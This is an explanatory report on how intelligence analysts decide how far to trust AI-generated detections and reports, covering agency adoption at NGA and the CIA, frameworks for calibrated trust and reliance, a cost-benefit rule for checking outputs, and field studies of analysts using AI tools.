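# How intelligence analysts decide how far to trust machine-generated intelligence

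## What machine-generated intelligence is and what it means to trust it well

Machine-generated intelligence is any detection, summary, assessment or report that software produces wholly or largely on its own and that people then use as intelligence. Examples include a box that a program draws round a suspected missile launcher in a satellite photograph and a program's draft assessment of a foreign government's plans. Analysts in the United States now receive such outputs every day and must decide whether to accept, check or reject each one.

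### What an analyst does

Intelligence services exist because decision-makers cannot be everywhere. *AI and Expertise*, published under the pen name Martin in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes intelligence work as delegation. Decision-makers rely on an intelligence service to observe for them and to do much of the interpretation. A policymaker cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, so a case officer recruits somebody who can. Satellites photograph missile sites that a military planner will never visit, and eavesdroppers intercept the calls of people plotting an attack.

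Analysis comes after collection. An all-source analyst, who draws on every kind of collection, starts with a question that an official needs answered. She gathers the relevant reports and asks how each source could know what it reports and what reason it might have to mislead. She compares rival explanations, chooses the one the evidence best supports, and states how confident she is. Colleagues review the draft before it goes to the reader as a finished product, with the main conclusions (the "key judgments") at the top.

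Much of an analyst's work never reaches the policymaker who reads her report. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* points out that the finished document leaves out the hypotheses she considered and her doubts about a source. Policymakers have therefore always had to take a good deal on trust. Machine-generated intelligence puts the analyst in the same position with some of her own material, because she receives an output without seeing the work behind it.

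### Where software enters, and how far

Imagery is the clearest case. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite pictures and makes maps for the US government, expects the amount of data it handles to nearly triple. NGA's explainer on geospatial intelligence, *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, describes how the agency copes by using computer-vision models to scan images and video, pick out objects, and direct analysts to activity that looks abnormal or significant. Rear Admiral Michael Baker, the agency's associate director for operations, described the same process from an analyst's point of view in June 2026, in remarks reported in MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*. He said he runs computer vision over an image first, which helps him know which images to look at. He then works out what the objects mean, and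 his observations go back into the system as data. As a result, an analyst may never open an image that the model passes over.

Agencies also use machines to process text. NGA's Maritime Safety Office uses a program to categorise 1,100 automated messages a day. The program cut data-entry errors by 35 percent, according to Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (2025). Another NGA tool collects notices, maritime periodicals and port websites to track the condition of harbours. The CIA tried out AI for data processing and translation, among other uses, in some 300 projects in 2025, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*.

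Using AI to draft analysis is newer. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced that the agency's analytic platforms will include AI "coworkers" to help draft key judgments, edit for clarity, flag trends, and compare drafts with tradecraft standards (for US analysts, mainly those in Intelligence Community Directive 203). He expects officers to manage whole teams of AI agents within a decade. He also disclosed that the CIA had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. GovExec's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) says only that AI was used to "generate" the report, while Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says no human was involved in writing it. The disclosure is good evidence that the CIA has begun generating intelligence reports with AI, but because neither outlet describes the report's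 subject or who checked it, it is weak evidence of what the software can do unaided.

The numbers at NGA are larger. Its Maven program, which grew out of a 2017 Pentagon AI project, detects and identifies objects in imagery and video. By May 2025 it had 20,000 active users, more than four times as many as in March 2024, and the agency was sifting millions of detections a day, according to Whitworth. Maven is a targeting program, so many of those users are probably not analysts in the sense above. NGA also buys machine-made analysis from commercial firms through its Luno contracts, which cover unclassified work such as economic monitoring. Defense Daily's *Vast Majority Of Luno Contracts Use Artificial Intelligence, NGA’s Commercial Chief Says* reports that 85 to 90 percent of those awarded so far use some form of AI, a share that shocked the official in charge.

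*Rear Adm. Michael Baker* (Edwards, 2026) reports that NGA requires new hires to show that they can work with AI and manage data, and existing employees to take training in both. Since 2025 the agency has also attached a standard disclosure to AI-generated products. CIA Director Ratcliffe spoke in June 2026 of "widespread adoption". In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026), he said that the agency would take "smart risks" and could not wait for a risk-free approach, but that good intelligence would always require good judgement.

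Nearly all of this comes from officials with a programme to promote, and they mostly count users, projects and contracts. They do not say how often the outputs are wrong or how often analysts accept them without checking.

### Outputs an analyst could have produced, and outputs she could not

How hard an output is to judge depends a good deal on whether a person could have produced it. George Ellison, of the University of Lancashire's Centre for Intelligence Studies, bases two June 2026 essays on this point, neither of them peer-reviewed. In *Understanding AI-Enabled Outputs*, Ellison (2026) calls an output AI-facilitated when software does work that trained analysts could do themselves, such as locating and collating documents, standardising formats, sorting, summarising or drawing charts, but does it faster and on a larger scale. AI-generated outputs come from techniques that find patterns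 analysts could not have found unaided.

Most of those techniques are forms of machine learning. In supervised learning, a program starts with data in which the answers are known, such as records of ships and their cargoes. It tries many formulas, keeps the one that best reproduces the known cargoes, and applies it to ships whose cargo nobody has inspected. In unsupervised learning, the data include no known answers. The program groups ships that are similar on measures its user has chosen, and someone then has to work out what the ships in each group have in common in the real world, if anything.

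An analyst can check an AI-facilitated output by redoing some of the work. If software has sorted five thousand cables by topic, she can sort fifty by hand and compare the results. Ellison (2026), in *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, thinks a standing procedure requiring such a sample may be enough in many cases. She can't check the cargo estimates this way because there is no version made by hand to compare them with, and the formula may be too complicated for her to interpret, even if she can follow the arithmetic.

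She can still ask whether the conditions hold under which such an estimate is worth anything. Ellison names three. The data must contain the information that the pattern depends on, and enough of it. The analysts must know the subject well enough to interpret what comes out. And the pattern must turn up again in comparable data that people gathered in a similar way. Even when all of this holds, he sees five limits:

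- The estimate is more accurate for the average of the sample than for any single case in it.
- It carries over to the wider population only if the sample truly represents that population.
- It gives no interpretable evidence about what causes what.
- It will rarely be accurate about the future, and then only if outside changes do not disturb the processes that produced the data.
- Its coming true does not prove it right, because chance, or people acting on the forecast, may have brought the event about.

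The limit on single cases is probably most serious for intelligence work. Officials usually want to know whether a particular freighter is carrying weapons, rather than what is true of the average freighter. Many of their questions also concern unprecedented events, as Ellison notes, and there may be no comparable data to learn from in those cases.

The distinction is blurry, and Ellison concedes that tools often mix the two. In object detection, for example, an analyst could find the launcher in the photograph herself, which makes the detection AI-facilitated, but the detector is a product of machine learning, which he puts on the other side. An analyst can check a summary of ten reports by rereading them, but with forty thousand she can confirm that a particular line exists and still have no easy way to find what the software left out. So a more useful test may be whether somebody could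 reproduce the output, or a fair sample of it, in the time available. Ellison's account also fits a program that classifies or estimates better than it fits a language model that drafts prose, and the CIA is moving toward drafting.

Ellison concludes that every analyst needs training in AI literacy. Analysts should be able to establish what kind of question a tool can address and whether the decision-maker is asking that kind of question. They should know what data the tool was trained on and how closely those data resemble the data at hand. They should also know whether the output is a description, an estimate, a classification or a causal claim, since each supports different uses. He does not expect them to learn to build or run the tools. But he does not want them to leave these matters to specialists, who may have a commercial or professional interest in promoting a tool and whose own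 training often skips such questions. He worries most about outputs that match what the analyst already expected, because those get the least scrutiny. The list is sensible, but Ellison supports it only by argument, without a trial in which trained analysts judged outputs better than untrained ones.

### Trust and reliance

The basic account of trust in machines predates these tools and comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with automated systems. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could come to harm. Reliance is what the person then does, which for an analyst means accepting, checking or rejecting an output.

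Trust in a system does not always determine whether an analyst uses it. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a system shape trust, and trust shapes what a person intends to do, but circumstances also affect what the person does. An analyst may trust a detector but not use it because starting it takes longer than reading the image unaided. Another may distrust the detector but still pass on its output because a briefing begins in ten minutes.

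People outside intelligence have also trusted automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See, following Parasuraman and Riley, call the first kind of failure misuse and the second disuse. Two narrower terms are overreliance, which means accepting wrong outputs, and underreliance, which means rejecting correct ones.

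Suppose a detector searches satellite images for mobile missile launchers. An analyst trusts the detector if she expects it to be right when a warning to her government depends on the answer. She relies on it when she puts a flagged launcher into her report without opening the image. If the flagged object is actually a fuel truck, she has overrelied. If she dismisses a correct flag because of last month's false alarm, she has underrelied, and a real launcher leaves its garrison unreported.

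Calibrated trust varies with how reliable the system is on the task at hand. Suppose 95 of every 100 launchers the detector flags in open desert are real, but only 60 of every 100 it flags in snow. An analyst who has 100 flags from each and accepts them all will accept 45 false launchers, 40 of them from the snow. If the false alarms make her distrust the tool and she rejects every flag, she will lose 155 real launchers. With calibrated trust she would do far better, accepting most of the desert flags and checking the snow images herself.

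Lee and See use "resolution" for how finely a person's trust tracks differences in what a system can do, and "specificity" for whether that trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than the whole system. Both matter as much as the overall level of trust. An analyst can correctly believe that this detector is right a little more than three times in four and still not know which flags to check.

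According to Lee and See, people base their trust in a system on what they learn about its performance (what it does and how reliably), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers made it). Most of this information describes the system in general, but an analyst assessing one flagged image also needs information about that image and its flag.

A trust cue is any information that accompanies an output and that a person uses to judge how far to rely on it. Four kinds are directly relevant to machine-generated intelligence. Traceability is whether an analyst can follow a claim back to its evidence. Accessibility of methods is how far an analyst can learn and understand how the software produced an output and how well its method performs. Recency is how recently somebody collected or verified the underlying facts, which may be long before the date on the product. Provenance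 is the record of where data or a product came from and what people or programs have done to it since. A label saying that a machine wrote the text is a very simple form of provenance.

Any of these cues can raise an analyst's trust without improving her judgement. If a reassuring note appears with the false launchers as often as the real ones, she may accept more flags of both kinds and be no better at telling them apart. So we need to find out whether each cue helps an analyst tell good outputs from bad or only makes outputs look good.

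## How to measure whether an analyst relies on a machine too much or too little

An analyst with a thousand flagged images in her queue can't open every one. Accepting one unchecked is a mistake only when the likely benefit of checking it would have outweighed the time and effort. It therefore helps to know which outputs she ought to check before counting the ones she accepts.

### When a check is worth its cost

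Let p be the chance that an output is right, L the loss from acting on it if it is wrong, d the chance that checking would find the error, and V the cost of checking. Checking pays when

(1 − p) × L × d > V

The left-hand side is the average loss that a check prevents. The launcher detector's flags are right 95 times in 100 in open desert and 60 times in 100 in snow. Suppose that acting on a false flag wastes 300 minutes of the analyst's time, that opening the image takes her 15 minutes, and that she recognises a false flag 80 percent of the time when she looks. Checking a desert flag saves 0.05 × 300 × 0.8 = 12 minutes on average, which is less than the 15 minutes it takes, while checking a snow flag saves 96 minutes. With these figures, she should check any flag whose chance of being right is below about 94 percent and accept the rest unchecked. If the flags feed a warning to her government,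 L is far larger and she should check the desert flags too.

The rule only compares checking an output with accepting it unchecked. Where a check has almost no chance of finding the error, as with cargo estimates that nobody can redo by hand, it isn't worth doing however high the stakes. The analyst then has to accept the output based on what she knows of p, or leave it out. The rule also helps to explain how a trust cue could help her. The cue could give her a better idea of p for the output in front of her, or it could reduce the effort of checking or make a check more likely to succeed.

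*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) builds a similar comparison into a mathematical model of a worker who can do a task herself, hand it to an AI system, or hand it over and check the result. Catching an error brings her the benefit of success and spares her the penalty for failure, but only if she redoes the task correctly, and redoing it takes effort. She also weighs the consequences for herself, which may differ from those for her employer. If a false desert flag sets the analyst back 300 minutes but sets her agency back 3,000, skipping the check is sensible for her even if she is neither biased nor lazy, while the agency forgoes 120 minutes to save 15. The model also has tipping points, so of two workers who differ only slightly in how well they spot errors, one may check the results while the other hands everything over unchecked.

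People do seem to check a machine's answers more when checking is easier or the stakes are higher, as the rule predicts, at least in mazes. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five online experiments in which 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time. In the largest mazes, participants accepted fewer wrong answers when the screen highlighted the proposed path, so that they could see where it crossed a wall. In the smallest mazes, which were easy to solve alone, the highlighting made no detectable difference. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance. In one version the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and the 15 people who saw it accepted none of the wrong answers. Analysts'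 errors may be harder to spot than a path through a wall, because an analyst can look at a decoy launcher and still not recognize it as a decoy.

### Why base rates matter

The calculation above took p as known, but p is easy to get badly wrong. Suppose a detector finds 90 percent of real launchers and raises false alarms on 5 percent of other scenes. Although these error rates seem low, most of its alerts will be wrong if only 2 percent of scenes hold a launcher. Of 10,000 scenes, 200 hold one, and the detector flags 180 of them. It also flags 490 of the other 9,800. The analyst receives 670 alerts, of which 180, or about 27 percent, are right.

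The 2 percent is the base rate, meaning how common the object is before anyone runs the detector. If a developer tests the same detector on images half of which contain launchers, about 95 percent of its alerts will be right. That figure is accurate for the test images, but an analyst who assumes it applies to her own region will accept hundreds of false alerts.

Only 20 of the 9,330 unflagged scenes hold a launcher, so the detector is right not to flag about 99.8 percent of them. An analyst who never opens an unflagged image will rarely be wrong about one, but will still miss a tenth of all the launchers. With the same 15-minute check and the same 80 percent chance of spotting the error, opening an unflagged image is worthwhile only if missing a launcher is at least as bad as losing nearly 150 hours of work, and missing a nuclear missile is plausibly worse than that.

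Doctors can also mistake the share of cancers a test catches for the chance that a positive result is correct. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard example of breast cancer screening. If 1 percent of the women screened have the disease, and the test catches 80 percent of cancers and correctly clears 90 percent of healthy women, only about 7 percent of positive results are correct. Physicians often give the 80 percent figure instead. The paper also reports an experiment in which 46 lay people diagnosed fictitious patients with help from two versions of an AI tool, one of them trained on data containing too many dengue cases. Participants were worse at judging when to rely on that version, while their reliance improved over time with the version trained on balanced data. The study was small, but it suggests that using a tool does not by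 itself teach people to correct for skewed training data.

An agency can estimate p by checking old outputs whose truth it has since learned, though this gets harder as the system improves. *The Verification Tax* (2026) examines how many such cases an auditor needs to verify that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. For a margin of error proportional to the error rate, the number needed grows at least with the inverse square of that rate. A system that is wrong one time in a hundred therefore needs roughly a hundred times as many cases as one that is wrong one time in ten. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions, the paper puts the smallest verifiable miscalibration at about 2.8 percentage points for a model with a 16 percent error rate. Having another AI model grade the outputs does not solve the problem, because no method can guarantee a good estimate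 without known answers.

### Counting what the analyst accepts

Three figures describe an analyst's reliance on a machine, given a set of outputs known to be right or wrong. The overreliance rate is the share of wrong outputs she accepts, and the underreliance rate is the share of right outputs she rejects. Discrimination is the share of right outputs she accepts minus the share of wrong outputs she accepts. It is zero if she accepts both equally often and 100 percentage points if she accepts every right output and rejects every wrong one.

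Suppose an analyst receives 100 outputs, of which 80 are right. With no cue, she accepts 90 percent of the right ones and 90 percent of the wrong ones. Cue A, perhaps a reassuring badge, raises both figures to 95 percent. With Cue B, she still accepts 90 percent of the right outputs but only 40 percent of the wrong ones.

| | Right outputs accepted (of 80) | Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | Overreliance rate | Underreliance rate | Discrimination |
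|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 72 | 18 | 90% | 10% | 0 points |
| Cue A | 76 | 19 | 95% | 5% | 0 points |
| Cue B | 72 | 8 | 40% | 10% | 50 points |

Only cue B improves calibration, because it alone makes her acceptance depend on whether the output is right. Yet cue A would look like a success in many evaluations, because she accepts more outputs and would probably report more trust. Her accuracy also improves. If rejecting a wrong output counts as a correct decision, she makes 74 correct decisions with no cue, 77 with cue A and 84 with cue B. Cue A raises her accuracy because most of the outputs are right, so accepting more of everything adds more right outputs than wrong ones. With cue A she accepts four more right outputs and one more wrong one, so she is worse off if accepting a wrong output does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

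Accuracy is nonetheless the most common measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that set out to measure whether people rely on AI advice appropriately. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, and eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, a measure that would also favour cue A.

In the no-cue case, the analyst seems to rely on the machine both too little and too much. If she had accepted everything, she would have made 80 correct decisions instead of 74, which suggests that she relies on it too little. But 18 of her 26 mistakes are wrong outputs that she accepted, which suggests that she relies on it too much. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out the same puzzle in published experiments and deals with it by separating two losses. Reliance loss comes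 from following the machine too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong occasions. Information about the system's general accuracy could fix the first, while the second may require better information about each case or a stronger motive to examine it.

They measure both losses against an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly. This seems fairer than a raw overreliance rate, which penalizes an analyst for accepting an error that nothing on her screen could have revealed. They also weigh mistakes by how serious their consequences are, so a wrong choice between two nearly equal options counts for little.

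### Resolution and specificity

Lee and See would say that an analyst's trust has poor resolution if she believes the launcher detector is right 80 percent of the time in desert and 75 percent in snow, when the true figures are 95 and 60. Trust can also have functional or temporal specificity. An analyst whose trust has high functional specificity might trust the detector to find launchers but not to identify their type. One whose trust has high temporal specificity would trust it less once the adversary changes its camouflage.

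Measuring overreliance or underreliance requires separate acceptance rates for each terrain, task and period, because a pooled figure hides the differences. Suppose the analyst knows only the terrain for each flag, and she accepts all 100 desert flags and rejects all 100 snow flags. She has then accepted 95 of the 155 right flags (61%) and 5 of the 45 wrong ones (11%), so her discrimination is about 50 points, as good as with cue B. But she has also rejected 60 flags that marked real launchers, so discrimination needs to appear alongside the underreliance rate.

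### Finding out whether she relied on the machine at all

If an analyst has already decided that an object is a launcher before the machine flags it, her agreement with the machine is not reliance. Many recent experiments therefore ask for a person's own answer first, then show the AI's answer and let the person revise. They count only cases in which the person's first answer differs from the AI's. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. Both are proportions, and a perfect score on each is 1.

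Raees and Papangelis found this two-step procedure in 20 of their 22 experiments. It fits some intelligence work badly. At NGA, Admiral Baker runs computer vision before he looks at an image, so there is no earlier human answer to compare with the machine's. An agency could still have analysts read a sample of images unaided first, but this would test them under conditions unlike their ordinary work.

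Agencies also need outputs that they know to be wrong. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes exercises to test whether people at work follow AI advice that is worse than their own judgement, and notes that an experimenter could vary whether the advice is better or worse. This might mean planting false alerts in an analyst's queue and counting how many the analyst accepts, with someone ready to remove them before they reach a finished report. One weakness is that planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

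### Why a questionnaire is not enough

Asking analysts how much they trust a tool takes far less effort than the other methods, but a high rating, such as six out of seven, is ambiguous. Drawing on earlier work on visual analysis software, Boley and Sun (2022) note in *Trust Calibration as a Function of the Evolution of Uncertainty* that trust tends to be high both when there is little uncertainty and the analyst knows it, and when there is a lot and she hasn't noticed.

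Ratings can even be misleading. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on displays that made people think before accepting an AI's advice, in which participants performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. Hood's research, discussed later, also found a gap between stated and actual reliance. Questionnaires may still help explain why analysts avoid a good tool, but judging whether their reliance is appropriate requires observing what they accept and reject.

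### What Sandia found in 2020, and what has changed

Sandia National Laboratories, which works for the US nuclear security agency, studied this problem before language models reached most analysts. Its report, *Research Needs for Trusted Analytics in National Security Settings* (Stracuzzi and Speed, 2020), reviewed work from computer science, statistics, human factors and several branches of psychology. It found that researchers in these fields rarely interacted or cited one another. As a result, they had no agreed theory of what influences trust and no well-established way of testing it.

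Stracuzzi and Speed also argued that developers should aim for tools that people use correctly and that improve decisions, rather than aim for trust. They warned that a person who claims to distrust a tool may still be swayed by it. Their example was a doctor with a coronavirus test result. If her diagnosis differs from the best possible one, she may have given the test too much weight, misread the symptoms, or reasoned badly from sound evidence, and an observer usually can't tell which. An observer usually can't tell why an analyst rejected a correct flag either, and in national security may never learn that the flag was correct.

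In 2023 the Pentagon set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation. As part of the center's work, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, collected data from 114 soldiers who used or watched armed drones and robots in exercises, simulations and demonstrations. They wrote a new trust questionnaire because the existing ones came mostly from civilians. Answers to one group of questions that sounded favourable to trust ran in the opposite direction from what they expected, and they concluded that this version of the questionnaire may not be a clear measure of trust. They also recorded what the soldiers did, but were still analysing that data when they published.

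Researchers have better ways to measure an analyst's reliance than they had in 2020, and their terminology has improved somewhat. Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, offer defence testers working definitions that separate trust from trustworthiness, and Guo and colleagues supply the kind of formal framework that Sandia found missing. But researchers have not settled on a single framework. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used overall rates of over- and underreliance, ten used the measures based on an initial answer, and two used a third scheme based on whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the decision. Twenty of the experiments tested people who were not experts in the task, and seven used a simulated AI.

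## What has raised or lowered analysts' trust in real work

Unlike volunteers in experiments, analysts at work have deadlines, colleagues and often a tool they have used for years. For *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work*, Dorton and Harper (2022) therefore asked people with careers in intelligence about real occasions when they had gained or lost trust in an AI tool.

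The researchers used the critical incident technique, an interview method from the 1950s in which people describe a specific event instead of giving general opinions. *Evidence-Based List of Exploratory Questions for Artificial Intelligence Trust Engineering (ELATE)* (Dorton and Stanley, 2024) includes a shortened version of the interview guide. The interviewer asks the person to think of an AI tool that they really trust or do not trust, and the event that made them feel that way. Background questions cover how much training they had, whether they had a say in choosing the tool, and how critical the task was on a scale of 1 to 10, where 10 means that an error will cause deaths or make the mission fail. Most of the interview is about the event itself.

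Dorton and Harper gathered accounts of 30 incidents from 29 people, including collectors and analysts, who had worked across the US military and intelligence agencies. They searched each account for factors that earlier research had linked to trust. Explainability (whether the person could understand what the tool was doing and why) and performance were the most prominent. Most incidents involved two or more factors.

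In *Trustable AI*, an early article from the same project, Dorton and Harper analyzed nine stories from naval intelligence, a small part of the sample. Four were about gaining trust and five were about losing it.

| Factor | Stories of gaining trust (of 4) | Stories of losing trust (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 3 | 5 |
| Usefulness for the task | 3 | 3 |
| Endorsement by others | 2 | 0 |
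| Errors and false alarms | 0 | 3 |
| Predictability | 0 | 0 |

Errors lowered trust in a tool, but nobody gave a lack of errors as a reason for trusting one. Dorton and Harper suggest that people may experience a lack of errors as usefulness, or may expect some errors in work as uncertain as submarine warfare. Explainability may have ranked first partly because they defined it broadly, to include understanding what the tool does, how and why, as well as any feedback it gives. They also collected only stories in which trust changed, so the counts don't show how often an explanation leaves trust unchanged.

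### Knowing how the tool works

An aircraft carrier's crew was qualifying for a deployment off the coast of Virginia. While the watch supervisor was briefly out, a junior watchstander reported a dangerous air threat to the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's defence. The officer nearly sent the crew to battle stations, then realised that the threat could not be there, given the ship's position, the contact's distance and other intelligence on the threat's location. The software labelled every contact as the most dangerous thing it could not rule out. The watchstander did not know about this setting, and the software displayed no reason for the label.

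Such a setting is defensible in a system meant to miss nothing. But it means that the label indicates only a possible identity, and the watchstander treated it as confirmed. The watchstander should also have doubted the label because hostile aircraft are extremely rare off Virginia.

The officer then stopped trusting the watchstander, the supervisor and their whole section, who needed nearly half the deployment to win that trust back. The watchstander became afraid to make decisive calls. Dorton and Harper point out that the officer might have hesitated over a real warning from the same section, so relying too much on software in one case could have led to relying too little on the people who ran it.

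A collector of intercepted signals knew that a tool was good at pointing out signals worth a look but bad at identifying them, used it only to point them out, and was happy with it. Lee and See would call this trust with high functional specificity. It is the clearest example of calibrated trust among the naval stories, and it came from knowing the tool's weaknesses. By contrast, a ship's captain could not tell whether it was safe to override a navigation tool, because nobody knew how it arrived at its recommendations. Search and rescue planners could not find the errors in a mapping product for much the same reason.

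Users may also want to see the raw data behind the software's output. One of Dorton and Stanley's interviewees said users were angry when a new version of a tool stopped showing that data. They had relied on faint signals in it to notice when the AI had missed something. Their loss of trust seems at least partly justified, since they had lost a way of catching missed detections.

In most of the stories, it is harder to tell whether trust moved in the right direction. The captain may have been wrong to doubt the navigation tool. People also tell these stories after learning the outcome, which can change their memory of how well they understood the software. To judge whether the new level of trust was correct, a researcher would need the tool's track record on that task, which interviews rarely provide.

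### Other people's part in it

In *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Dorton (2022) went back to the 30 incidents and found 27 cases in which a person's trust depended on how somebody else dealt with the tool. "Supradyadic" means beyond the pair, or dyad, of one user and one machine.

Seventeen of the 27 concerned things that happened before the person used the tool. Ten of these were about whether users or subject experts had helped to develop it, and seven were about how people had prepared the data. One participant lost trust because the analysts who labelled the training data had to choose a label even when they did not know the answer, and could not record how confident they were.

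Seven cases arose during use. In four of them, people who were not using the tool confirmed or disputed its output. In two, the participant had watched colleagues become so dependent on a tool that they could no longer recognise its errors. In the last, a technician across the hallway could fix a failure quickly. Only three cases arose after use. Two concerned what colleagues did with the outputs, and one concerned having no way to report problems to the developers.

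In one of the cases about outputs, a team needed a month or longer to work out a figure. By the time it finished, people had already latched on to a number from an AI tool. The team's answer was different, and it was a range, which people found less satisfying than a single number. The analysts then had to tell these people, in effect, to tell their bosses that they had been wrong. The participant who described this case had complained earlier in the interview that the developers knew the mathematics but not what the users were trying to achieve.

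The analyst's trust in the tool fell partly because its readers had relied too heavily on a wrong number. The number's precision probably helped to persuade them. An exact figure can therefore increase trust even when only a range is justified.

These influences differ in how much they could help an analyst tell a right output from a wrong one. If someone else independently reached the same conclusion, that is evidence about the particular output she is judging. Knowing who labelled the training data tells her something about the tool's general reliability, but little about which outputs to check. Having a helpful technician nearby makes faults easier to fix, but gives her almost no evidence about whether a particular alert is correct.

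Dorton cautions that bad training data may just be a sign of bad performance, which ordinary accounts of trust already cover, and that some of the cases may be about whether the tool suits the work. He sorted the incidents into themes himself, and several themes rest on one or two cases. The finding that other people matter is plausible, but there are too few cases to rank their effects. *Systemic Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that researchers often examine trust in AI too narrowly and would benefit from studying people more in their natural settings.

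### How checking falls off with use

The critical incident technique is likely to miss slow changes because the interviewer asks for a defining event. One such change appeared in tests of SmartBook, an early tool for drafting situation reports from news articles. Gangi Reddy, Lee and colleagues built the tool and tested it mainly on coverage of the war in Ukraine (*SMARTBOOK*, 2023). The program grouped the articles from each two-week period by event. GPT-4, a language model, then wrote questions about each event and short answers with links to the articles.

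Ten military intelligence analysts and two decision-makers from Canadian government boards tested the tool. The analysts had one to ten years' experience writing intelligence reports, and seven rarely used language models. Each participant explored the tool freely, took a guided tour and gave an interview. The analysts also filled in a questionnaire.

At first the analysts were sceptical and checked thoroughly that the sources were authentic and that SmartBook had represented their context correctly. They checked less as they got used to the tool. Eight of the ten agreed that the information was accurate and reliable. Three felt they needed to do further research before trusting it, and three did not. Two said their trust depended on "impact severity", meaning the harm that would follow if they passed on something wrong. The decision-makers also thought sources were important, but cared more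 about getting the information quickly and in the right format.

The two analysts who mentioned severity were reasoning much as the rule for checking recommends. The general decline in checking is harder to judge. An analyst who has checked many claims and found them sound has good reason to check fewer. But when Gangi Reddy and colleagues automatically tested SmartBook's citations, the cited passages fully supported only about 69 percent of sentences. If that figure is right, an analyst who carefully checked ten sentences should have found about three without full support, which would not justify checking less. However, the test may have been too strict, and a sentence can be true even if its citation does not support it.

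A separate editing study found fewer problems with what SmartBook wrote than with what it left out. An experienced analyst edited 94 summaries until they met professional standards, deleting about 2 percent of the text and adding about 50 percent. The analyst left 15 percent of the summaries unchanged. Of the rest, more than half lacked important information and 18.6 percent contained something inaccurate. An analyst who checks a summary only by following its links would probably find some of the inaccuracies but few of the omissions.

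These findings describe a system from 2023. Newer models may well make fewer errors, but if analysts check less as a result, they will also catch fewer of the errors that remain. Gangi Reddy and colleagues recorded how much the analysts checked and how they felt about the tool, but not how many wrong statements the analysts accepted, so it is unclear whether trust grew faster than the tool's reliability justified.

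### Better answers with a tool than without

In Germany, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) compared people who had an AI tool with people who did not, which neither the interviews nor the SmartBook tests did. Their study, *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, randomly assigned 30 soldiers from a master's programme in intelligence and security studies to work with or without AI. A technical problem removed one person, leaving 14 with AI and 15 without.

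The AI group used deepCOM, a demonstration system that used AI to answer typed questions with cited sources, summarise articles, and tag the names of people, places and organisations. The control group used the same interface, but with a keyword search and the opening words of each paragraph instead of summaries. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Military Intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes deepCOM as developed jointly with the start-up Aleph Alpha. One of the authors works at Aleph Alpha, although the published article declares no conflict of interest.

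Participants had to brief a military leader on the sarin attack of April 2017 in Khan Shaykhun, Syria, which killed at least 86 people. Western governments blamed a Syrian air strike, while Syria, Russia and Iran claimed that a conventional bomb had hit an insurgent store of poison gas. Participants all worked from the same 50 media articles. About a third dealt directly with the attack, a third mentioned it in passing, and a third were unrelated. A keyword search could not separate them because every article contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas".

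The participants had 25 minutes to answer factual questions, citing a source for each answer. They then had five minutes to rate how likely statements were to be true and how confident they were in their judgements. Nitzl and colleagues scored them against seven experienced military analysts, who did the same task without AI or a time limit and took 3 hours and 49 minutes on average.

The AI group scored 18.2 points on the factual questions and the control group 11.5, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.007). Because the study had few participants, the size of the difference is uncertain, and a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads gives a 95 percent interval of about 2 to 12 points. The gain was clearest on questions with short factual answers, such as how many people the attack had injured. The AI group had no significant advantage on questions that called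 for longer arguments.

The AI group's probability ratings were also closer to the experts', with an average deviation of 0.85, compared with 1.04 for the control group (p = 0.047). One statement was that the gas had been something other than sarin, chlorine or a mixture of the two. Almost all the experts and most of the AI group rated this highly unlikely, while the control group on average rated it unlikely.

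These results are good evidence that a tool like this helps students answer factual questions under time pressure. They are weaker evidence about experienced analysts or other subjects, since the study used only one scenario. They also can't support Nitzl and colleagues' suggestion that AI saves time, because both groups had the same 30 minutes. And because the three functions were tested together, the results can't show which of them helped.

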